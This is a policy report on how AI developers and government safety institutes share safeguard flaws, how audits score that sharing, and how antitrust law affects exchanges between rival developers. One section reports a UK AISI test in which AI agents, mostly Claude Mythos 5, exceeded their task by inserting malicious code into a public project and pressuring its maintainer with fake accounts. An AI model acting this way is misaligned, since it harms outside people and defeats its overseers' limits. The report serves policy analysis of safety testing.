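OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on 22 September. The White House had asked them not to share these with UK AISI until American officials had finished their own tests, according to a Politico report cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A senior US official explained that "they're American companies" and called this the policy for every new frontier model. After the release, UK AISI could presumably use the public versions, like anyone else in Britain, but it lacked the special access, such as to versions with safeguards removed, that had made its 2025 work possible.

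The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had dropped the request within weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried Reuters' summary of the story, to which neither company had responded. The testing is voluntary, but the White House's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents with their models.

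The episode shows how little control UK AISI has over its own work. It had good relations with both companies for more than a year, but lost early access because of a request from a third party. A later report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists "Lack of statutory powers for model access" among the gaps in British regulation. A British law could require companies to provide models as a condition of selling them in Britain, but it couldn't stop the US government from asking them to refuse.

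### Passing a flaw to someone else

If developer A gives CAISI the disguised chemical-weapon request from the earlier example, and the request also works on developer B's chatbot, NIST's two announcements don't make clear whether CAISI may warn B. The 2026 announcement says the agreements support information-sharing, but doesn't say with whom. A could permit the warning. Otherwise, whether CAISI may warn B would depend on the confidentiality terms, which the announcements don't include.

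If CAISI also has an agreement with B, it may not need to pass anything on, because its testers can try the same kind of disguise on B's model and report the result to B as a flaw in B's own product. B would get the prompts it needs without learning that A had the same problem. A might object that CAISI was using its confidential material to help a competitor, but testers who work on one company's safeguards inevitably bring what they learned to the next.

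In the summer of 2025, UK AISI was testing both OpenAI's safeguards and Anthropic's. Neither company reported that the institute had told it about a particular flaw in the other's safeguards. The most likely benefit to each company was that the testers had practised on the other's defences.

Sharing between the American and British institutes has mostly depended on the developers too. Anthropic had a separate agreement with each institute and gave both of them its classifiers, so neither had to ask the other for a copy. A developer can tell an allied government about a flaw directly, unless its own government objects, as the US government briefly did. Institutes in other countries do not have this access to the companies by default, and Thurnherr's proposed tiers would keep pre-release results from most of them.

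### What the institutes publish

UK AISI publishes some test findings itself. For example, it has reported on its tests of whether three named Anthropic models, including a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5, would misbehave in simulated scenarios. In August 2026 it disclosed much more, after one of its own tests went wrong.

The test compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an AI agent practises hacking. UK AISI ran seven models 122 times in all, with open internet access and the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual traffic. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says they found 10 runs in which an agent had acted against people or organisations outside the test. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.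 The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Separate actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Readers can calculate rates from these figures, which they can't do from the 2025 posts. But the rates need careful interpretation because the runs weren't all independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. UK AISI had also set up some runs incorrectly, which led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without going outside the task. A model that was given more of those runs would look worse than it was.

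UK AISI published within about a week and admitted these mistakes, along with its failure to monitor the tests as they ran. On 23 October AISI (2026) followed with an investigation of the model. Its researchers rebuilt the scenario as a simulation, ran models through it again and questioned them about the limits of the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

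Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the same day, and it gives the same count of nine runs in 43. In 2025 both organisations benefited from a story of successful cooperation. This time their interests conflicted, since UK AISI would look better if the model was to blame and Anthropic would look better if the test was. Their agreement on the basic facts is therefore more convincing than their agreement in 2025.

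This openness doesn't show that UK AISI would publish a jailbreak over a developer's objection. People outside the test had already seen the malicious code, and UK AISI had to contact GitHub, which hosted it, so the incident would have been hard to keep quiet. A description of a model's misconduct also helps criminals much less than a working jailbreak does. The institute and Anthropic also seem to have coordinated the timing, since their publication dates match, although each did its own analysis.

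Any company with an AI agent could read the reports and build a similar test for its own models, whether or not it belongs to the Forum or has an agreement with an institute. Other developers rarely get this opportunity from a closed channel.

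## What audits of public documents can show about private sharing

Most closed channels have no public account as detailed as UK AISI's incident report, so outside researchers have scored companies on whatever public evidence of sharing they can find. These researchers have less reason than the companies and institutes to make the channels look good. But they can't see what is shared through the channels, and their scores are easy to misread.

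### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked 16 companies against the commitments that the first seven of them made in July 2023. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence up to 31 December 2024. Companies could earn points only for material they had published themselves, so leaks and press reports didn't count. Two team members separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team then settled any disagreements.

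The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. Random scoring would produce agreement on about half, so this is weaker agreement than it sounds. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on vague commitments and uneven documentation. They published a reason for every final score, so readers can check any they doubt.

Four of the indicators concern information sharing.

| Indicator | Companies that passed | Main evidence |
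|---|---|---|
| Shares information with other companies | 9 of 16 (56.3%) | Often membership of the Frontier Model Forum |
| Shares information with governments | 2 of 16 (12.5%) | Agreements with the US AI Safety Institute |
| Belongs to a forum or mechanism for sharing | 16 of 16 (100%) | Membership of the institute's consortium |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 of 16 (43.8%) | Mostly membership of the Frontier Model Forum |

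Every company met the criterion of belonging to a forum because each had joined the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which NIST set up. The commitment required only membership in a forum. The researchers did not count consortium membership as evidence that companies shared information on risks, because it was unclear whether members did so there.

They also didn't count it as sharing with the government, although a government agency ran it. To earn that point, a company had to share something that wasn't public, and only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had, through their 2024 memoranda with the institute. Selling AI to a government agency, testifying to Congress or answering an investigation didn't earn it. Meta claimed to have met the sharing commitment by publishing material on its models' abilities and limits, but this didn't count either.

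The average across the four indicators is 53%. Without the one that everybody passed, it is 37.5%.

The companies did worse on encouraging outsiders to report flaws, averaging 34.4%. This commitment had two indicators, one for offering bounties or prizes and one for including AI systems in an existing bug bounty. Eight of the 16 companies passed neither.

### What a zero or a point is worth

A company that scores zero for sharing may still share a good deal without publishing anything about it, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company may also not be free to reveal what it has told a government or a competitor, so confidentiality terms alone can produce a zero.

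A zero is stronger evidence that a company doesn't do something when companies that do it usually advertise it. For example, if 50 of 100 companies share findings privately and 15 of those publish evidence of it, the other 85 get a zero, even though 35 of them (41%) are sharing. If 50 of the 100 run a bug bounty and 48 of those advertise it, 52 companies get a zero, but only 2 of them (4%) have a bounty. Companies have good reason to advertise bounties, since researchers can't enter one they haven't heard of. The 34.4% for outside reporting is therefore probably closer to the truth than the 12.5% for sharing with governments.

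An audit can also award a point for sharing that may not have happened. Amazon and Anthropic passed the test of sharing with other companies because they belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, but the evidence stopped in December 2024, three months before the Forum's members signed their agreement to share. An auditor with only the membership list of the US government's AIS system would likewise have passed every participant, although hardly any contributed indicators in 2017 and 2018.

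Google and Meta each earned a point for including AI systems in their bug bounties. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported in 2026 that both companies exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for security flaws, so the bounties might not help a researcher who finds a jailbreak.

The Forum's six members had the six highest overall scores, averaging 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. Only about 5 points of that gap come from the two indicators on which companies most directly earn credit for membership. The rest could be because members behave better, or because they are large companies with more staff to document what they do.

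### Promises in safety frameworks

Companies' promises are easier to audit than their conduct because the promises are written down. Many frontier developers publish a safety framework that explains how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks on 65 criteria, one of which is whether the company shares information with industry peers and government bodies.

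| Score for sharing | Companies |
|---|---|
| 90% | Anthropic, G42 |
| 75% | Amazon |
| 50% | Google DeepMind, NVIDIA |
| 25% | Meta, xAI, Cohere |
| 10% | OpenAI, Microsoft, Naver |
| 0% | Magic |

Companies scored well if they promised to give particular information to particular recipients. Anthropic promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than the company's "ASL-2" security standard, and to tell bodies such as safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum about worrying CBRN capabilities. Google DeepMind listed what it would share but described the recipients only as "appropriate government authorities". OpenAI mentioned working with government and industry bodies without specifying what it would tell them.

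Companies scored lower for wording such as "may" and "aim to", because a company that says it "may" notify the authorities keeps its commitment whether or not it does. xAI's February 2025 framework committed the company to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain circumstances. The August version changed this to "we may notify", and xAI lost marks for the change.

The wording of a promise is a poor guide to what a company does, though it is reasonable to mark down a vague one. OpenAI got 10% here but full marks for sharing from Wang and colleagues, and it was working closely with UK AISI on its safeguards in the summer of 2025. Companies can also fall short of firm promises. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. California's SB 53 may make promises vaguer, since it allows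 fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework.

Some of the scores are open to question. Microsoft scored 75% on a separate criterion for sharing evaluation results with "relevant stakeholders", partly because it appeared to give the Frontier Model Forum substantial detail about its safeguards. That is hard to reconcile with its 10% for sharing with peers and governments. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI, the non-profit where they did the work, helped G42 write its framework, which tied for the highest score on sharing.

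A company's overall marks also reveal little about sharing. The sharing criterion is worth a third of the transparency score, which is 5% of the governance score, which is a quarter of the total. A company that went from 0% to 100% on sharing would gain less than half a percentage point overall.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The newest grades are in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which covers nine companies and evidence up to 3 June 2026. One of its 37 indicators concerns telling governments, peers or the public about serious incidents and dangerous capabilities. Expert reviewers don't score that indicator separately. They give a single grade for information sharing and public messaging, a category with ten indicators. The table compares five companies' grades with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

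| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Evidence in 2026 on notifying governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A− | B+ | Procedures for reporting incidents by the legal deadlines |
| OpenAI | B | B− | "No policy" |
| Google DeepMind | C | B− | Aims to tell authorities about serious unmitigated risks |
| Meta | D− | D+ | Summaries of risks from internal use, "as appropriate" |
| xAI | C | D | No information found |

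These grades are a poor measure of private sharing. The category also covers publishing the standing instructions given to a chatbot, lobbying on safety laws, and endorsing a statement, promoted by the Institute itself, against building superintelligence. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator. On sharing with peers, the Institute gave reviewers the same evidence for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta: the Frontier Model Forum's agreement and the Forum's statement that members had used it. Those four companies' grades range from B+ to D+, so the differences must come from something else.

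OpenAI's "No policy" is more informative than a blank because it comes from the company's answer to a survey. According to that answer, OpenAI has no written requirement to notify any external body. OpenAI may still share a lot voluntarily, and it has legal duties to report some incidents. But the answer suggests that an employee who finds a dangerous flaw has no company rule to cite if managers would prefer to keep quiet.

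Asking companies directly fills some of the gaps left by missing documents. The journalist Melissa Heikkilä did this for MIT Technology Review in 2024, a year after the White House commitments, and six of the first seven signatories replied. According to Wang and colleagues, Heikkilä found less evidence of progress on information sharing than on red-teaming. But companies still choose what to tell a journalist, and the Future of Life Institute likewise has to assume that companies' official reports are true.

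A search can miss public information. The entry for xAI is blank, although NIST had announced the company's testing agreement with CAISI on 5 May, four weeks before the Institute stopped collecting evidence. The blank may be correct in a narrow sense, because letting officials test a model isn't the same as promising to report incidents. But a reader could wrongly conclude that xAI had no arrangement with the government.

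### Figures that events have overtaken

The 12.5% for sharing with governments is the most out of date. CAISI now has agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, so at least 4 of the 16 companies would pass, or 25%. (xAI has one too, but was not among the 16.)

The Forum's March 2025 agreement probably did not change the 56.3% or 43.8% figures, because all six members already had both points. But it improved the evidence for those points, which in 2024 was often only membership in the Forum.

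At least three of the safety frameworks have newer versions. Anthropic replaced its own in February 2026, and Google DeepMind and Meta have also issued updates, so their scores of 90%, 50% and 25% apply to old documents. The July index is also dated, because its evidence stops the day after President Trump signed the June executive order on AI testing, before the export controls on Anthropic's models and the UK AISI incident.

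### What a channel could publish

More careful scoring can't make up for unpublished evidence. Wang and colleagues recommend that public commitments come with regular reports on what each company has done, starting perhaps six months after it signs. A closed channel could meet much of this need by publishing a few totals. The invented numbers below are for one year of an exchange among six developers.

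| Statistic | Example | Use to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct findings shared | 40 | Shows whether members use the channel |
| Members that contributed any | 4 of 6 | Reveals free riding |
| Findings that affected more than one developer | 18 of 30 tested | Shows how often a warning is relevant to others |
| Median time to fix | 9 days | Shows how fast members act |
| Flaws still open after 90 days | 5 | Reveals repairs that have stalled |

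None of these numbers would help anyone reconstruct an attack. The share of findings that affected more than one developer is probably the most useful, because it tests the main reason for having an exchange. Developers need each other's warnings much more if 60% of jailbreaks work on a competitor's model than if 5% do. The percentage should include only findings that another developer has tested, because otherwise a member could make its models look safe by never checking.

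The median time to fix should likewise include flaws that are still open. If members have fixed 25 of 40 flaws, the median for those 25 is the 13th-fastest repair. The median for all 40 falls between the 20th and 21st, which could be weeks slower.

If only two of the six members contributed, each could subtract its own findings from the total and learn exactly how many the other had sent. Publishing rounded figures once a year would make this harder. Attackers could also use the median time to fix to estimate how long a new jailbreak lasts, but they can learn that by retrying the jailbreak each day.

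Companies already publish comparable numbers about misuse. Anthropic releases counts of banned accounts, appeals and law enforcement requests, according to the Future of Life Institute. But a channel's members would be counting their own findings and could improve the totals by sharing flaws that are easy to fix, so somebody independent would need to check the records. Government inspectors discovered how few AIS participants were contributing because they could examine the system itself. An auditor of an AI exchange would need similar access and the freedom to publish unwelcome results. None of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored contains a promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

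## Competition law and exchanges between rival developers

Developers say they would share more with each other if competition law (antitrust law in the US) were clearer. The Frontier Model Forum's members are competitors, and courts are suspicious of agreements between competitors because companies can often make more money by agreeing not to compete. The legal risk depends on what the companies exchange and what they promise each other. Sending a rival a jailbreak is very different from fixing prices with it, but some companies want to go well beyond exchanging jailbreaks.

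### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 is the main US law on agreements between companies. It forbids every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade, so a plaintiff has to prove an agreement. A company that decides on its own to delay a model because of a worrying test result doesn't violate Section 1, even if a competitor then independently decides to do the same.

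Taken literally, Section 1 would forbid most business contracts, since almost any contract restrains somebody. Courts narrow it by applying one of two tests, as Felstead explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026). Under the per se rule, a few kinds of agreement, such as fixing prices or dividing up markets, are illegal whatever the companies' reasons. The plaintiff only has to prove that the companies made the agreement. Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, under which the court weighs the harm to competition against the benefits.

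The benefits used to justify an agreement between rivals have to be benefits to competition, such as a cheaper or better product. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). A company may therefore have no defence if it says it acted for public safety, but it has a good one if it says it improved its product. A company that shares a jailbreak finding can usually say both, because customers also want a model that strangers can't easily misuse. Companies that agree to delay a model can rely only on public safety, because customers go without the better product for a while.

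### Four exchanges between rivals

The table applies these tests to four things that developers A and B from the earlier example might exchange. The risk ratings are rough judgements because courts don't seem to have ruled on any such exchange between AI developers.

| Exchange | What B learns about A's business | Likely test | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak and its fix | One weakness in A's safeguards | Rule of reason | Low |
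| Signs of a hostile account | Which account A suspects | Rule of reason, unless they agree to ban the user | Low to moderate |
| Test results for A's unreleased model | What A will soon sell | Rule of reason | Moderate |
| Promises to delay a release | When A will release its model | Possibly per se | High |

The risk rises because B learns more about A's commercial plans and has less reason, or less freedom, to compete.

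When developer A sends developer B a jailbreak and describes the filter that stops it, B can make its chatbot safer, and both companies remain free to set their own prices and release their own models. Sharing the filter carries slightly more legal risk than sharing the jailbreak. If A and B agree that their chatbots will refuse the same chemistry questions, a plaintiff could argue that they have stopped competing on how helpful the chatbots are. The Forum's work on dual-use prompts comes closer to such an agreement than its exchange of jailbreaks does.

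Signs of a hostile account, such as payment details or a pattern of questions, are also fairly safe to share as long as each company decides independently how to respond. If two companies agree not to serve the account's owner, they have organised a group boycott, and courts condemn some boycotts per se. An innocent owner would also have a strong reason to sue. The Forum's members may have avoided discussing how to counter distillation because of these risks.

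**Results from an unreleased model** are commercially valuable even when companies exchange them for safety reasons. Suppose developer A tells developer B that its next model is unusually good at finding software flaws and will be ready in January. B can prepare its defences. But if B had been rushing to release a competing model in October, it now knows it can take its time, or charge more until January. A could reduce the risk to competition by describing the dangerous ability without giving a date, or by telling a government institute, which could then test B's model for the same ability.

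Promising to delay a release is the riskiest exchange because it limits what the companies sell. Courts call this an output restriction, and the Supreme Court has said that courts ordinarily condemn such agreements per se. The details of a delay matter, though. Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it and notifies other developers, who pause work on similar models. They all resume once they have dealt with the danger.

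If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is small, but they are unlikely to all pause. A signed agreement would be more reliable but carry much more legal risk. Alaga and Schuett also describe a middle option, in which each developer signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead thinks this is easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. The terms that would make a pause work, such as binding commitments, compliance checks and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement.

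Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition. It exempts those that promote technical or economic progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable and enough competition remains. Britain's Competition Act 1998 contains much the same ban and exemption. Felstead notes that the EU considers joint research most likely to promote progress when the partners contribute complementary skills or assets. Two developers that are good at finding different kinds of flaw would fit that description. Companies would probably find it harder to use the exemption to defend an agreement to slow technical progress.

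### Why company lawyers are cautious

A lawyer who reviews the exchange of a jailbreak can say that an antitrust claim would probably fail, but can't rule one out. Lawyers used to have some guidance from the Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors, which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in 2000. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 because they relied on outdated policy statements and didn't reflect later developments in the law, and did not issue a replacement.

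The withdrawal of the guidelines probably matters less to AI developers than it seems. The guidelines were general and did not mention AI. They included "safety zones" for collaborations that the agencies would not normally challenge, but one covered only companies with a combined market share of 20% or less. The Forum's six members would surely exceed that in any market for frontier models. Still, companies could learn from the guidelines how officials would analyse an agreement outside the zones.

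Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review of a particular plan, or the FTC for an advisory opinion on it. Just Security points out that the answer often takes months. That may be acceptable for a permanent exchange like the Forum's, which took a year to set up, but it is too slow for an engineer who has just found a jailbreak and wants to call a counterpart at another company.

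Federal officials also can't protect a company from everyone else who might sue. Customers can bring class actions and claim treble damages, which are three times their loss, and state attorneys general can bring cases that federal officials would have declined to bring. Suppose a court finds that an exchange cost customers $50 million. The companies then owe $150 million. If a company's lawyer thinks there is a 1% chance of this, the expected cost is $1.5 million before legal fees. The companies that receive a warning get most of its benefit, so the sender may decide that the risk isn't worth taking, even though the warning could be worth far more than $1.5 million to the public.

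The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the risk for some joint projects. Congress passed it in 1984 and extended it to joint production in 1993. It requires courts to judge a qualifying project under the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss, so the companies in the example would owe $50 million instead of $150 million. Because the Act covers experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information, Felstead thinks a well-drafted safety project could qualify.

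However, it excludes agreements that restrict output, so it can't protect a joint delay. Companies also have to notify the government of their project to get the full benefit, which Just Security considers impractical for fast-moving work that often has no formal contract. This objection is stronger for informal calls between engineers than for the Forum, whose members already have a signed agreement they could describe in a notification.

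### Antitrust fears or rivalry

It is uncertain how much antitrust law contributes to the lack of sharing. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have all suggested that antitrust concerns hinder cooperation on security. According to Just Security, employees at leading developers often say off the record that their companies' lawyers are a central reason the companies don't do more. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, predicted in 2024 that without guidance or a safe harbor, cautious legal teams would allow hardly any cooperation between ordinary employees.

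Most of these witnesses want the law changed. The companies would gain from an exemption, and the Just Security article comes from people who had drafted a proposal for one. Felstead, who wrote both articles above and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, also argues for reform. Their evidence may still be accurate, and people inside a company are well placed to know what its lawyers told them. But legal advice is also a more comfortable explanation for not sharing than unwillingness to help competitors.

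Competition could also easily keep developers from sharing findings. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called the competition between them "pretty ferocious" at a forum in August 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). The Just Security article considers antitrust fears a central factor, but accepts that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation.

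Several facts in the record help to separate the two explanations:

- The Forum's members have exchanged jailbreaks since 2025 without any exemption for AI. Antitrust law therefore doesn't prevent this kind of sharing, although it may have made the agreement slower to write.
- Many organisations left the government's AIS system despite the 2015 Act's antitrust protection, so removing the legal risk doesn't guarantee sharing.
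- Some developers exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for security flaws. Antitrust law can't explain this, because the researchers who would report those jailbreaks mostly aren't competitors.
- Rivalry is a poor explanation for the lack of joint action against distillation, because the developers all stood to gain from stopping it.

Antitrust law therefore convincingly explains the lack of joint action, but it is probably only a minor reason for the limited sharing of jailbreaks between Forum members. It may matter more for companies outside the Forum, particularly startups, which have no ready-made agreement and fewer lawyers.

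Companies could provide much better evidence of whether antitrust law prevents sharing by recording how often their engineers ask to share findings and how often their lawyers refuse. If a company's engineers asked to share 40 findings with competitors in a year and its lawyers blocked 15 on antitrust grounds, the law would clearly be a serious obstacle. If the engineers asked only three times and the lawyers agreed each time, something else would probably explain the lack of sharing. Some engineers might not ask because they expect a refusal, but the company could find that out with a survey.

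### Guidance from the agencies

The quickest remedy would be new guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC. In 2026 the two agencies asked for public comments on replacing the withdrawn guidelines. RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and several others urged the agencies to cover AI security in the new ones. Some of these groups rarely agree on regulation, which suggests the idea has support beyond the AI companies. The Trump administration had also promised in April to help companies coordinate against distillation.

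Just Security reported that the agencies had issued no guidance on AI security by 4 August, and antitrust experts were still asking for some in mid-November. Ferguson might be sympathetic to them, since he voted against withdrawing the old guidelines when he was an ordinary FTC commissioner.

Guidance could help most with the first two exchanges in the table. The agencies could state that companies may send each other jailbreaks, fixes and signs of hostile accounts if each decides independently what to do with them. A lawyer could then approve a whole category of exchanges instead of examining each one. The agencies could also explain which details to leave out when an exchange concerns an unreleased model. As Felstead suggests, they could say when they would judge a joint pause under the rule of reason. This would be less reassuring, because a private plaintiff could still ask a court to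 apply the per se rule.

Like the 2014 statement on cyber threats, the guidance wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or states. A later administration could also withdraw it, as the agencies withdrew other guidance in 2024. These limits make guidance a weak basis for an expensive permanent exchange, but they matter less for sharing a jailbreak that will be obsolete in a few months.

### The bill of July 2026

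Congress could give stronger protection. On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides, a Democrat and a Republican from each chamber, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. Like the 2015 Act on cyber threats, the bill would protect companies that exchange information or help each other for a security purpose. It would also protect agreements to delay developing or releasing AI, which the 2015 Act does not mention.

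The bill applies only to six kinds of risk, which Just Security lists. The examples here are illustrative.

| Covered risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Weaponisation or theft of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that significantly threatens national security, including by distillation | A Chinese developer copies A's most capable model |
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons | A's disguised chemical-weapon request |
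| Certain serious risks to critical infrastructure | A model helps criminals shut down a power grid |
| A substantial loss of the ability to oversee or disable AI | An agent learns to evade its monitoring |
| AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of the risks above | A model trains a successor that its developer can't control |
| Vulnerability to unauthorised access that creates one of the risks above or that one of the four countries directs | Russian agents get into A's internal systems |

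The list covers many of the same findings as the Forum's agreement and omits mostly the same ones. Ordinary distillation by a company outside the four named countries would not qualify unless it fell under another heading. Unlike the Forum's agreement, the bill would protect any developer, so A could warn a startup as safely as it could warn Google.

The bill makes this protection an affirmative defence, so the company would have to prove that it qualified. It would have to show that it acted in good faith and solely to deal with a covered risk. It would also need reasonable internal controls on the use of anything it received. If B's safety team received A's jailbreak, for example, B would need a way to stop its product team from studying A's filters. The Forum has described no way of enforcing its own limits on use, so the requirement for internal controls could improve on current practice.

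The word "exclusive" may cause trouble because developers have a commercial reason to stop distillation as well as a safety one, so a plaintiff could argue that safety wasn't their only purpose. Congress presumably doesn't intend this result, since the bill's supporters present stopping distillation as one of its main uses, but a cautious lawyer would still worry about it. A company might also have to fight an expensive lawsuit before a court accepted its defence.

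The bill has stricter rules for agreed delays. Companies must notify the Justice Department before they act, and the department could ask a court to stop conduct that violated the antitrust laws. A court could order even good-faith conduct to stop if it was reasonably likely to make a covered risk worse. For example, the risk could grow if American developers agreed to hold back a model that hospitals and power companies needed for finding their own security flaws.

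Just Security concludes that these safeguards make abuse highly unlikely. This conclusion is more persuasive for sharing than for delays. A company that misuses a jailbreak report learns a little about a competitor's filters. Companies that agree on a delay could all save money on computing power and keep charging for their existing models, and an outsider would find it hard to judge whether a danger had required the delay. The Justice Department could investigate after receiving notice, but it would have to rely largely on test results from the companies or CAISI.

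### The dispute over slowing down

Companies' requests for an antitrust exemption became much more controversial in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for one that went far beyond sharing findings. It would let competitors work together to slow the improvement of their models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers must slow down so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, responded favourably.

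On 18 September, within about a week of the essay, four paying users of AI services filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in northern California, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). They accuse the companies of restraining competition by publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. The court appears not to have ruled yet.

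The users will have to prove an agreement. An executive who praises a competitor's essay hasn't promised anything, and Amodei's request for an exemption suggests that he thought the companies still needed permission. But an agreement doesn't have to be in writing, and the users may look for private messages or a coordinated change in release dates. If the case reaches discovery, they could ask for communications between the companies, possibly including messages sent through the Forum, to which three of the four belong. Although the suit isn't about sharing jailbreaks, it could make lawyers more nervous about any contact between these companies. It also shows that customers can sue quickly, without waiting for the government.

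Government officials were unsympathetic too. On 15 September, Ferguson said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" when companies ask for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He argued that new regulations would make it harder for competitors to enter the market, while an exemption would let the established companies cooperate. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. In October, the Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", business slang for building barriers against new competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

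This suspicion is reasonable, because a company that is ahead can benefit from a slowdown that gives its competitors less chance to overtake it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made his proposal, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse", but propose a way to structure safety talks between the companies in the meantime.

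Most of the experts who answered a question from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, also opposed an exemption. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November, quotes their answers without saying who gave each one. The most common view was that companies need no exemption but that guidance would be useful. One expert recalled a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another wanted the government to regulate AI directly because the major developers had shown they lacked the right incentives. A third preferred guidance to legislation because officials can update it more easily as the technology changes. At least one was open to a formal exemption, on the ground that explicit coordination would otherwise be a slippery slope.

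The Chamber asked about competitors that slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, and Ferguson and the administration were also responding to a debate about a slowdown. Their objections are much weaker against an exemption limited to red-team findings. When one developer tells another about a jailbreak, neither sells less, and a new competitor is no worse off unless the others refuse to warn it. A law could address that exclusion by protecting only exchanges that smaller developers can join on reasonable terms.

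Some cases fall between sharing findings and delaying releases. Just Security gives the example of several companies that want the government to have more than 30 days to test their unreleased models. Each might refuse to wait alone because a competitor could release first, but an agreement to wait together might count as an output restriction. Similarly, if company A's new model could exploit a flaw in company B's product, B might ask A to wait two weeks for a repair. A could decide to wait on its own, without promising anything, which would be much safer legally than a mutual agreement. An embargo on publishing a jailbreak differs from these cases because it delays a report rather than a product.

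The July bill protects both sharing and delays, so opposition to delays could also block the less controversial protection for sharing. Congress could separate the two, or the agencies could issue guidance on sharing now and leave delays to Congress. If Congress decided that some models were too dangerous to release, it could also require developers to stop. Felstead notes that such a requirement would largely remove the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring with each other.

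### The attempt to use the defence bill

Supporters of an exemption have also tried to put one in the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported on 17 September that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the bill earlier in the year. But the article describes this as an attempt, so the provision may have been dropped by then.

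By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). In early November, industry groups were still asking Congress to use the bill to renew the 2015 Act (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups want cyber threat-sharing law renewed through defense authorization bill*). It is unclear whether the final bill will contain an exemption for AI companies. If it only renews the 2015 Act, developers will still be protected when they share some cyber jailbreaks, but A's lawyers will still have to decide whether A can safely send B the chemical-weapon prompt.

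## Liability, public disclosure and trust in government

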